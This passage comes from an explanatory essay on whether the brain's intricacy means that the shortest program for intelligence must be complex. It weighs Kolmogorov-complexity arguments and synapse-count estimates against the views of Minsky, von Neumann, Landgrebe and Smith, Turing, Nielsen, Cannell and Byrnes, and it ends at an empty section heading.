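# Does the complexity of the brain mean that an intelligent algorithm must be complex?

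## What the question asks: whose complexity, and which algorithm

The human brain is one of the most intricate objects known, and many people infer from this that even the shortest program that produced intelligence would have to be enormously complex. The inference matters to neuroscientists who hope for a compact theory of the brain, and to anyone trying to guess how much design an intelligent machine requires. Michael Nielsen takes up the issue in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to an online textbook on neural networks. The answer depends on what "complex", "algorithm" and "intelligence" mean, so these terms need to be defined first.

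*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of neurons in the brain at 86 billion, with about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. The most precise count, which covers only the neocortex, is 164 trillion, give or take 17%.

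The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that a sample of four can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same technique on five female brains and counted 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual number, although the lower count came from Lent's group. A third more or fewer neurons makes little difference to the argument here, in which the gaps are a factor of a thousand or more.

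### Length, running time and data

Here, "complex" means long to describe. A thing's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down, and its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Complexity and intelligence* (Parisi, 2018) gives the example of a sixty-digit number that can be written out in full or produced by the much shorter instruction to print 11 to the power 57.

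The length depends a little on the programming language. It does not depend on it much, because a program in one language will run in another once somebody adds a translator, and the translator has a fixed length however long the program is. If K₁ and K₂ are the complexities of an object x in two languages, then

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the languages and not on x. For a very short program the constant can swamp everything else. For objects that run to billions of bits it hardly counts.

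The digits of pi show how far appearances can mislead. The first million of them fill a book of some three hundred pages, and a reader leafing through it would find no pattern at all. Written as compactly as a patternless list of digits allows, they come to about 3.3 million bits. Yet all of them follow from a formula that John Machin found in 1706:

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239), where arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − …

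A program that adds up the two series in whole-number arithmetic and prints the result takes a few lines, perhaps 300 characters, or 2,400 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the book is therefore at most a few thousand bits, less than a thousandth of its size. Printing a billion digits instead of a million adds only three zeros to the program.

Someone who had only the book and had never heard of pi might never discover this. Parisi explains that no program can find the shortest description of every object. So failing to find a short description of something is weak evidence that none exists.

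von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe (2022), in *A Theory of Natural Intelligence*, apply the same distinction to the brain. The information that it takes to describe a structure, part by part, may exceed the information that it takes to generate the structure by many orders of magnitude. Neuron and synapse counts measure the former.

A program's length is different from its running time. A program that uses Machin's formula is short, but to reach a million digits of pi it must add about 700,000 terms of the slower series, each calculated to a million places. A longer program that contains the digits can print them immediately. The physicist Charles Bennett defined the "logical depth" of an output as, roughly, the time its shortest program takes to produce it. The shortest program isn't necessarily the fastest (*Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, 2012). But a short program can also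 be quick, and Parisi gives the example of a random-number generator a few lines long that produces 8 gigabytes of numbers.

In an abstract reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Bennett gives the human body and the digits of pi as examples of deep objects. A random sequence and a perfect crystal count as shallow. Some of what impresses people about the brain may be depth. An organ can result from a very long process and still have a fairly short recipe.

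The amount of data a program needs is separate from its length and speed. A learning program might be short and fast at every step, yet still require a million examples where a child requires five. Parisi describes the number of examples needed to determine a rule as a less well understood question, whose answer depends on how the learning machine is built. So even if intelligence has a short program, that program might need a lot of computation to run or a lot of data to train.

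### What a working mechanism proves

A system's function is what it does, and its mechanism is the particular set of parts and processes by which it does it. Imagine a clerk who multiplies three-digit numbers by looking up each pair in a printed table of 810,000 entries, and whose answers are always right. A program for multiplying three-digit numbers therefore need be no longer than the table plus an instruction for looking things up. This is an upper bound, and it doesn't show how much shorter the program could be. The method that children learn at school does the same job in a few lines.

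The brain is in the position of the table. Suppose someone writes down every part of a working brain that matters to its abilities, together with the rules by which the parts affect one another, and feeds the file to a simulator. The file and the simulator together make a program with the brain's abilities. If F is the function, M is any mechanism that performs it, and K(F) is the length of the shortest program that performs it, then

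K(F) ≤ length of a description of M + length of the simulator.

The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain's physics matters to thought. Nielsen sees no serious doubt that an intelligent computer is possible. Those who do doubt it are making a different objection, since they think no program would be enough, however long.

The size of this upper bound can be estimated from the storage needed to list every synapse in the brain, which Nowinski (2024) calculated in *On human nanoscale synaptome*. In the simplest version, each entry identifies the two neurons and the two terminals that meet at the synapse. This takes 14 bytes, or 9 if the list does not keep repeating the name of the sending neuron. For 86 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, the list takes up 0.4 to 0.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). With 10,000 synapses each, it takes up 4 to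 6 petabytes. Von der Malsburg and colleagues allow 33 bits for each of 100 trillion synapses, which is about 0.4 petabytes in total, and they round this up to one petabyte.

These are wiring lists, which omit the strength of each synapse, how that strength changes with use, and the chemistry around the network. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful model needs. The real brute-force bound is therefore probably larger, though nobody can yet say by how much, and it would still be only an upper bound.

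The same authors distinguish an emulation, which produces a system's outputs through the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. In their terms, the brute-force program emulates a brain. The shortest intelligent program can reach the same abilities by any method, so it does not have to emulate or simulate any particular brain.

A lower bound is a length below which no program can do the task, and proving one requires an argument from the function itself. For example, suppose the task is to recite, on request, the telephone numbers of a million people, where each seven-digit number was chosen at random. The directory holds about 23 million bits. Because there are few short strings of bits, the possible directories outnumber the programs at least 21 bits shorter by more than a million to one. Each program can reproduce only one directory, so almost every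 directory of this kind has no appreciably shorter program. The proof doesn't depend on the mechanism, so it applies equally to paper, silicon and neurons.

Someone who wants to prove that intelligence is complex has to apply the same counting to thinking as to the directory, and show that the abilities themselves take many bits to specify. Inferring this directly from the brain's complexity leaves out that step.

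The brain's complexity might still be some evidence that an intelligent algorithm must be complex. If evolution usually found designs close to the shortest available, an intricate brain would be a sign that nothing much simpler works. But this assumption about evolution needs its own defence.

### The learner and what it has learned

So far, "the algorithm" has meant two different things. One is the learner, the program or innate design that exists before any experience and turns experience into skill. The other is the learner together with its learned content, which is everything it has stored by the time it is competent.

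Parisi's model of a learning machine keeps them apart. The machine has an architecture, a fixed function A(σ, J) that takes an input σ and gives an answer depending on a set of adjustable switches J. It also has a learning algorithm, which looks for switch settings that produce few errors on the examples so far. The architecture and the learning algorithm are the learner. The settings J* at which the search ends are the learned content. In an artificial neural network the content is the trained weights. In a person it lies largely in the adult synapses, while the learner comprises whatever is there beforehand, including reflexes and ready-made circuits as well as rules for changing synapses. (The genome offers one measure of how much design that can be.)

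The two lengths are related. Anyone who had the learner and a full recording of its experience could run the one on the other and get the adult back, so that

K(adult) ≤ K(learner) + K(experience) + c,

provided that the recording includes any chance events that affected the result. A hopelessly tangled adult brain is thus compatible with a short learner, so long as the learner has lived in a rich enough world or met with enough accidents along the way.

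Estimates of how much a person learns vary widely. Von der Malsburg and colleagues cite a rate of only 1 to 2 bits per second for what people take into permanent memory, which adds up to a couple of gigabits over a long life. If each of 100 trillion synapses held one bit of learned information, the total would be tens of thousands of times greater. The two figures do not strictly conflict, because the low one is an estimate of what goes in and the high one is closer to an estimate of capacity. But the gap between them shows that a synapse count is a poor guide to how much a person has learned.

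So the learner can be simple even if the learner plus its content is not. The telephone-directory argument is strong when applied to the content, because much of what an adult knows is arbitrary, such as which sounds go with which meanings, who is married to whom, and which of two similar mushrooms is poisonous. A few lines of code, however clever, could not regenerate such facts. The argument is much weaker when applied to the learner, which can pick up the facts from the world. But until it does, the learner, like a newborn baby, cannot do very much.

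### What counts as intelligent

For this question, an intelligent program is one that matches the range of human abilities, fast enough for its answers to be usable. The range matters most, because a program that only multiplies, or only plays one board game, can be very short. Its shortness is not evidence that a program could be short if it also had to hold a conversation, find its way around an unfamiliar town and learn a trade.

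Copying a particular person requires a longer algorithm than matching the human range. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true copy would have to include that memory and the other accidents of the person's life, whereas an algorithm that matches the human range doesn't need any particular person's biography.

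The length of the program also depends on what else we require of it. If it must know from the start everything that an educated adult knows, it has to include that learned content, which makes it longer. If it has unlimited time for each answer, it could be short but too slow to be useful in practice. Nielsen, who also sets the standard at matching or exceeding human thought, notes that there may be forms of intelligence that go beyond human thinking in some ways without including all of it. The shortest program for one of those might be shorter than the shortest program for ours.

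Given these definitions, researchers hold three views. The first is that intelligence consists of a great many different mechanisms, so any machine that matches it must contain roughly as much design as a brain does. The second is that a simple principle is enough, and that most of the brain's intricacy is either learned content or the biological machinery that carries out a compact learning method. The third is that the brain's complexity is little evidence either way, because evolution could well have produced an intricate organ whether or not a simple program for the same abilities exists.

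## The view that an intelligent machine must be about as complex as a brain

People who hold this view usually point out that the brain has many parts that do different jobs, and that nobody has found a single idea that accounts for all of them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, developed a theory along these lines in the 1970s and 1980s. In his "Society of Mind", human intelligence arises from a great many simple processes working together. He called these processes agents, and they differ greatly from one another. Minsky wrote of the magical trick that makes people intelligent, "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought the power of intelligence comes from diversity and not from one perfect principle.

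Nielsen quotes this passage in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, along with Minsky's 1994 reply to reviewers. In that reply, Minsky argued that the brain has hundreds of regions and nuclei (clusters of nerve cells) with significantly different architectures, and that many of them contribute to demonstrably different mental activities. He concluded that a word like "intelligence" refers to "complex assemblies of machinery". Evolutionary psychologists also point to behaviours found in every culture, such as music, dance, pronouns, verbs and a taboo on incest between mother and son. If each of these has its own machinery, in much the same place in everyone's brain, the designer of a comparable machine may have to supply each piece separately.

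Nielsen finds the argument interesting but not compelling. He points out that comets, planets and stars move in very different ways, yet one law of gravitation covers them all, so different brain regions might also arise from shared principles. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the anatomy settles the matter, but it shows only that such principles are possible, and nobody has yet found a law that does for the brain what Newton's did for gravitation.

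### Why one principle might not be enough

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, defended a version of the view that depends less on the number of human skills. He described intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", and meant that different parts of thinking do different jobs. He compared these parts to the heart, which doesn't run down prey itself but supplies oxygen to the rest of the body, so that a person without one would die. Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence similarly depends on several layers, including the senses, concepts and deliberation, and that a design missing any one layer would not be a mind at all.

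He blamed many of AI's early failures on "physics envy". Physicists win prizes for finding a simple layer underneath a complicated one, and AI researchers had hoped to do the same. They repeatedly picked out a single feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, treated it as the key to intelligence, and dropped it when it didn't work. But AI researchers already know that their bottom layer is ones and zeroes. Knowing this no more helps them build an intelligent machine than knowing that bicycles consist of atoms helps someone build a bicycle.

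Yudkowsky also had reason to expect the brain to be a patchwork, because evolution has no foresight and can add a part only if it is immediately useful given what is already there. He quotes the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who wrote that evolution has "no privileged tendency" to build simple and general principles into its designs.

That tells us what evolution is likely to produce, but Yudkowsky himself said that a human designer has other options. Evolution often finds good ways but rarely the best ones. A designer can plan several parts at once, and an AI need not retrace the history of our species. He expected programmers to clean up the human design to some extent, though he wanted them to do it nervously. For instance, a designer who left out face recognition because an early AI seemed not to need it might lose much more, since evidence from patients with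 brain damage suggested that the same machinery is also used to acquire other kinds of very fine visual expertise. Yudkowsky thus defended the need for a large amount of specific design, but he did not say that it had to be the brain's design, or the same amount of it.

Tooby (2015) later proposed, in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, that any program that makes its owner clever about one thing makes its owner stupid about others. If so, there is no master algorithm. In his account, evolution instead bundled many "idiot savants", each brilliant in its own domain (spatial relations, emotional expressions, contagion, the motion of objects) and hopeless elsewhere. Bundling them takes further design, because something has to decide which specialist to consult, translate between their different data formats, and settle conflicts. Tooby experienced such a conflict when he was stuck halfway up a cliff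 in the Sierra, with one program producing terror of the drop while another drove him to get to safety. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador reaches a related conclusion, that a machine with human-like abilities will need a brain-like design.

The iron law is plausible for a program that never changes, because a rule for reading anger in a face is useless for predicting an orbit. It is less plausible for a program that learns such rules. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have supplied a specialized system for reading, yet literate adults read quickly and without effort. The learning process that built this system was general enough to build something evolution had never selected for. So the wide range of specialized systems in an adult brain does not imply that the learner started with an equally wide range.

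Tooby also points out in the article that the universe is vast and brains are small, so evolution favoured tricks that were compact enough to fit in a brain and still brought large benefits. A collection of such tricks might not make a very long program.

If the brain has 500 distinct regions, and each requires 10,000 lines of code that no other region can share, the program would have five million lines. At 40 characters a line, it would take up 200 megabytes. The shortest of the wiring lists that Nowinski calculated, at 0.4 petabytes, is two million times longer. The inputs to this estimate are invented, but even if the program were a thousand times longer, it would still be far smaller than the list. The diversity Minsky describes is therefore a reason to expect a long program, but not one as long as a description of the brain.

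### Von Neumann's conjecture

To conclude that an intelligent program must be that large, one would have to show that the brain's behaviour cannot be described much more briefly than its wiring. The mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann suggested that this might be true of vision.

Von Neumann (1951), in *The general and logical theory of automata*, began from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's theorem about idealised neurons. Such a neuron fires, after a fixed delay, if enough of its excitatory inputs are active at once and none of its inhibitory inputs are. McCulloch and Pitts proved that a finite network of these neurons can produce any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. People had often claimed that no mechanism could do what the nervous system does. After the theorem, anyone who claimed this about a particular behaviour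 had to admit that they could not describe it fully.

Von Neumann thought that the real difficulty might be giving a full description, and his example was the recognition of triangles. A triangle with straight sides is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles whose sides are only partly drawn, and triangles indicated only by shading. Each addition makes the description longer, and a complete one would probably be vague at the boundaries as well as enormous. Recognising triangles is also a small part of recognising similar shapes, which is itself a tiny part of analogy in general. Von Neumann saw no basis for saying whether a full account would fill thousands of volumes, millions, or some impractical number. He considered it "perfectly possible" that the simplest way to say what a visual analogy is would be to describe the connections of the visual brain,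 in which case the real object would be the simplest description of itself.

Von Neumann made the most direct statement of the view that intelligence requires a description about as long as a brain's. He suggested that stating the principles of a simple system takes less space than describing its network, but that the reverse may hold for extremely complicated systems. This can be true of descriptions in words or ordinary logic, but not of shortest programs. A description of the network, together with a simulator, is already a program that reproduces the system's behavior, so the shortest such program can be at most about as long as the network description.

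Von Neumann gave no counting argument to show that the catalogue cannot be shortened, as one can for a random telephone directory. He mentioned that "some results in modern logic" pointed in this direction, and he was careful throughout to say "possible" and "not at all certain". His evidence is that the catalogue keeps growing as one tries to write it. This doesn't rule out a short description, because a multiplication table also keeps growing, and a short procedure for multiplying can replace it.

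A few drawings are enough to teach a child what a triangle is, because the child already tends to group shapes in some ways and not in others. This tendency is an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of its data to others. The bias has its own description length, which might be large. But we can't tell how large from von Neumann's triangle example, because he was trying to list the results of the bias one by one.

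### The complexity brake

Sixty years later, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves worried instead that nobody would understand the brain well enough to write the program. *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011) responds to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence by about 2045. It disputes his date but allows that such machines might arrive eventually. The forecasting project AI Impacts set out the argument's premises in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), roughly as follows.

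1. Human-level AI requires suitable software as well as fast hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. The understanding will not arrive by 2045. Discoveries come irregularly, and the deeper scientists go, the more specialised knowledge and the more elaborate theories they need. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".
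4. Duplication will not arrive by then either, because even a good scan is of little use to someone who does not know how the scanned parts behave.
5. Building from scratch will be too slow, because AI research is not accelerating enough and the complexity brake applies there too.

Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes a discussion of duplication that uses a bird as its example. To simulate a bird's flight, a programmer needs both a complete diagram of its anatomy and knowledge of "how everything functions together".

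Much of the argument depends on Allen and Greaves's outright assertion that, without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software". If this is false, the complexity brake may greatly slow neuroscience but have little effect on AI.

There are good reasons to think this view is false, at least as a general rule about building things. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of heat engines in 1824. The bird example has a similar weakness. Simulating a particular bird requires knowing a lot about birds, but a propeller and fixed wings are enough to fly.

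Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they don't understand. This only partly answers Allen and Greaves, who were right that a simulator needs rules for how each kind of part behaves. But to copy a brain, people need to know only how parts such as synapses respond to signals, which is much less than knowing how a hundred trillion synapses produce a thought.

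*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reproduces Kurzweil's reply, which was mainly that the genome is too small to hold as much design as Allen supposed. Kurzweil added that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. Machine learning makes this easier to see, because engineers write the learning algorithm and the trained network can work without anyone understanding its weights, as today's language models do.

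Engineers still have to understand how to build a learner and how to tell whether it is improving, but there is no obvious reason why this should get harder with every new detail that anatomists discover. AI Impacts objected that Allen's description of slow progress was purely qualitative. Without some measure of how much progress is still needed, slow progress doesn't show that the goal can't be reached by a given year.

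### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a far stronger claim, that nobody will ever obtain the necessary model. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argues that general intelligence requires human-like dialogue, and that no program can have it because programs can only carry out mathematical models and no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible. Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, bases the argument on complex systems in general. They restated it in October 2026 in response to their critics.

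*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), which restates the argument, uses "complex" in a technical sense that has nothing to do with length. A complex system in this sense is out of equilibrium, depends on its context, evolves, and has no stable range of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith count a human being in a natural and social environment as such a system, one that mathematics can capture only in part. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares this to the way a weather forecast captures the weather.

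The formal core of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over one long history is the same as the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate what happens otherwise with a gamble that they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether the player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Across many players, the average growth factor per round is

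½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which looks like a gain of 5%. But a single player who goes on playing will win about half the rounds and lose the other half, so the long-run growth factor per round is

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

which is a loss of about 5%.

The gap soon becomes enormous. If everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about £13,000, but a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 pence. Only about one player in seven ends up ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones account for nearly all of the average. The average is therefore a very poor guide to what is likely to happen to any particular player.

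Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A program's success on its training examples predicts its later success only if the later examples come from the same distribution. They argue that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the later examples will always come from a different distribution, and even excellent results in training don't guarantee success afterward.

The gamble doesn't quite support this. It is non-ergodic, but its rules are simple and never change. A learner that watched a few hundred rounds could work out both multipliers and the odds, and would then have good reason to advise against playing. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. But it still shows that non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model, so their argument depends on the further claim that the rules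 of human life keep changing in ways that past experience doesn't reveal.

People face that problem as well. Someone who grew up in one decade has to live in the next with only past experience and what evolution supplied. Human learners have no guarantee either, and they often make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. But earlier learning seems to count as preparation. A newborn baby cannot deal with a delayed train or an angry customer, and the adult who can has had decades of practice. Landgrebe and Smith also describe themselves as strict materialists. If materialism is right, some physical process in the brain uses past experience to respond adequately to new situations without a fixed distribution.

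In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) asks what it means to say that people cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes. Computer models are arguably the best tools we have for coping with hurricanes. If their flawed approximations are good enough, a machine can cope by using them, and if they aren't, people don't cope either. Good approximations may also be less scarce than Landgrebe and Smith suppose. Even the motion of three bodies under gravity generally can't be solved exactly, yet NASA hit an asteroid with a spacecraft.

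William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, questions Landgrebe and Smith's use of the word "impossible". In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second claim and compare it to Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Turing's result is proved by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Landgrebe and Smith describe the limits of existing methods and cite eminent physicists who doubted that better ones would come, but they offer no proof of this sort. Rapaport also notes that the experts they cite on complex systems seem to disagree with them, since the experts' textbook describes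 such systems as algorithmic.

In their 2026 restatement, Landgrebe and Smith concede that partial models of complex systems exist and run well on computers, and they give language models as an example. They say that a partial model can't reproduce human intelligence because intelligence needs the whole system, and they point out that even partial disturbances such as intoxication impair the brain. That shows how much a brain depends on its own parts, but not that every intelligent system needs those parts. Similarly, a petrol car stops if someone cuts its fuel line, although an electric car runs without one.

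They also say they do not consider the dynamics of a complex system uncomputable once known. The obstacle is learning them, which for a brain would mean specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which they exchange energy. Even an exact simulation of one brain, they add, would reproduce only a single history and not be a predictive model of an open environment. But every human being also has only a single history and is not such a model, and humans are still intelligent.

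### Which of these claims concerns the shortest program

Allen and Greaves argued that intelligence is hard to understand, but something with a short description can still be hard to understand. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells changes step by step. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Those are all the rules, yet there is no general shortcut for predicting what a large pattern will eventually do. Simon suggests that such digital worlds arguably have every feature on Landgrebe and Smith's list of what makes a system complex. Conversely, a random telephone directory contains millions of bits but nothing to understand. The shortest intelligent program could therefore be short even if the complexity brake is real.

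Landgrebe and Smith's claim is about what people can find out. If a brain's dynamics would be computable once known, then a program with the brain's abilities exists, even if nobody can ever obtain it. Their argument sets no lower limit on the length of such a program.

The remaining claim, that intelligence takes a great many bits to write down, is the only one that bears directly on the length of the shortest algorithm. Minsky, Yudkowsky and Tooby give reasons to expect that intelligence requires a good deal of design, but nothing close to as much as a full description of a brain. Von Neumann's conjecture, if true, would imply a description that long. But he had in mind the connections of an adult's visual brain, which include much learned content, and a description of the learner alone might be far shorter.

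## The view that a simple principle is enough

People who expect a short algorithm for intelligence usually mean a short learning algorithm that gets its knowledge from experience. Alan Turing proposed separating the learning algorithm from what it learns in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he also introduced the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the game well, half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate could write a billion in fifty years if they worked every day and discarded nothing.

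Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He pictured the child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism was so slight that something like it would be easy to program. He didn't expect the first attempt to work, so the experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution but thought it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can pick a change that might fix it.

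The child machine still needs information to fill its blank sheets. Turing saw that rewards and punishments alone would supply it far too slowly, because their number limits how much information a pupil can get from them. A child who received one every waking minute for twenty years would get about 7 million bits, at one bit each, which is less than a hundredth of Turing's billion. So a child machine also needs a richer channel, such as language.

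Turing gave no figure for the length of the child program, and he admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views. He also left open whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or to build in a complete system of logical inference, in which case definitions and propositions would take up most of its memory.

### Nielsen's argument from the history of science

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen bases his case for simplicity on how often scientists have found simple rules behind complicated phenomena. The law of gravitation, which he also used against Minsky, explains both the tides and the motion of comets. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table brought order to a bewildering variety of substances, and a few rules from quantum mechanics later explained the table. Natural selection explains why there are so many kinds of living things. Before each discovery,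 a sensible person might well have expected the explanation to be complex.

Nielsen's list leaves out subjects for which no simple explanation has been found. Nobody has found a rule that predicts the vocabulary of Hungarian, for example, and nobody is looking for one. His examples also do less than a program would have to do. Natural selection can be stated in a paragraph, but no one can derive a giraffe's anatomy from that paragraph. An astronomer can't work out where the planets will be from Newton's law alone, and has to supply their current positions, speeds and masses. A principle of intelligence could likewise be true and short but useless until somebody adds a great many details. The hope is that a learner can get those details from experience.

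Nielsen himself doubts that anyone will ever find an intelligent program of a thousand lines or fewer, or an intelligent neural network that is really easy to describe. He allows far more information for the principles behind human thought. He guesses that the genetic difference between human and chimpanzee brains comes to about 125 million bits, or 16 megabytes, and that it contains the most interesting of those principles. A thousand lines of code, at 40 characters a line, is 320,000 bits, so the amount of information he thinks people could one day understand is almost 400 times larger.

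He nevertheless recommends acting as though an extremely simple algorithm exists, because an optimist tries things and discovers more than a pessimist with better reasons. That may be good advice for researchers, but it isn't evidence about how long the algorithm is. He believes AI needs many simple, powerful ideas. He quotes the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said at a debate about AI in the 1980s that some of the developments under discussion might be a hundred Nobel prizes away.

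A hundred ideas, each taking a thousand lines of code, would make a program of four megabytes. Such a program would be much more complex than a single master equation, and Minsky might have liked it. It would still be a hundred million times shorter than the shortest list of the brain's wiring.

### Cannell's universal learning machine

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell (2015) tried to identify which parts of the brain do the learning and how much of the rest is innate. He opposed the view, popularized by Cosmides and Tooby, that the mind is a collection of evolved, specialized mechanisms. In his account, people are born with machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout of the brain's parts, and a small library of simple circuits, and they learn every other significant mental algorithm.

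Cannell argues that the size of a brain region is a poor guide to how much design went into it. The genome can specify every connection in a brain with a thousand neurons or fewer. It can't do that in a large brain, so it specifies modules instead, and each module grows by repeating a simple pattern. The human primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason to think it takes more innate design than any other module.

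In Tooby's account, choosing which specialized mechanism to use requires extra design. Cannell thinks the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn to make this choice by routing signals between the modules of the cortex. N modules have N² possible connections, and the basal ganglia could open some and close others to assemble a routine for, say, counting objects by eye. Only the routing circuit would then have to be innate, though Cannell isn't sure that the real circuit routes signals so freely.

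Cannell also says that 99.999% of the information in the adult mind is learned, which makes one hundred-thousandth of it innate. If each of 100 trillion synapses holds one learned bit, the innate part is a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. But if people take in only a couple of gigabits in a lifetime, as the low estimate has it, the innate part is about 20,000 bits, or some sixty lines of code. That is implausibly little for machinery that he himself calls somewhat complicated, so the percentage is best read as "nearly all".

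Cannell expects evolution to favour short designs because they are exponentially easier to find. A particular string of n bits turns up by chance once in 2ⁿ tries, so ten more bits make it about a thousand times rarer. He concedes that this advantage is hard to quantify. The argument is also weaker than it looks, because evolution can build up long designs by keeping what works and adding to it, rather than drawing whole genomes at random.

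Cannell's main evidence is that parts of the cortex can take over one another's work, as when surgeons rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the hearing area. A commenter on the essay was unconvinced, pointing out that brain regions have the same specialities in nearly everybody, and that damage to one can leave a person unable to recognise faces, often without full recovery. Cannell replied that both theories predict this, because once learned software occupies a piece of hardware, damaging the hardware also damages the software.

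The same reader made a better objection, that people learn from far fewer examples than artificial networks do. At the time, a network needed an enormous collection of labelled photographs to recognise objects well, and a million pairs of sentences to translate, which it still did worse than a person. This suggests that people have a stronger inductive bias, and so perhaps more innate design. But a strong bias can have a short description. For example, image-recognition networks need much less data when engineers make them apply the same detectors at every position in a picture, and this takes very little code. Quick learning shows that the brain's biases are good, but how long a description they need is still an open question.

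### Byrnes's "simple(ish) core of intelligence"

The most ambitious recent version of the view comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) starts from his view that language models could help with parts of founding a company, but could not write a business plan, start the company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Since people can do all of this, some algorithm can too.

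Byrnes's candidate for the simple principle is the cortex, which he takes to be more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections and runs across about 100 million similar units. Neuroscientists dispute how uniform the cortex is. For readers who doubt that it is uniform, Byrnes also argues that the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and that not much of it evolved after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

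He then points out that humans with this one brain design, unmodified, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which is straightforwardly connected to life on the African savannah. A person operating a new kind of robot by remote control gets better with a few hours of practice, without any evolutionary change.

Nobody knows how the cortex does this. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what its six or so layers do. Byrnes reasons that a correct and complete theory would let somebody write a simulation that could see, talk and run a company, and existing simulations are far more limited. He concludes that an important learning algorithm, which he calls the "simple(ish) core of intelligence", is still undiscovered. He thinks language models lack it and that their developers make up for this with huge amounts of computing power and labour.

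The point about farming and rockets is good evidence against a separate innate program for every skill, but much weaker evidence of simplicity, because a general-purpose design can be long. Accountants, physicists and people planning weddings all use the same spreadsheet program, which has far more than a thousand lines of code. The small genetic distance between humans and chimpanzees is also inconclusive. As Nielsen notes, the key to intelligence might lie mostly in what the two species share, in which case a minor upgrade to a large design would have made the difference.

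Rocketry was the work of hundreds of generations, not a single brain, and each generation started from what earlier ones had taught it. Byrnes can reply that people also made this culture, and he mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without first learning a grammatical language from anyone. This suggests that human learners do more than imitate, but linguists who believe in a specialised, innate faculty for language cite the same children as evidence for it.

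Byrnes also guesses that a human-level AI of the new kind could be trained from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, and that developers would need only 0 to 30 person-years to get from the first impressive system to superintelligence. These claims concern running time and research effort, and either could be wrong even if the program is short.

### What Byrnes has said since

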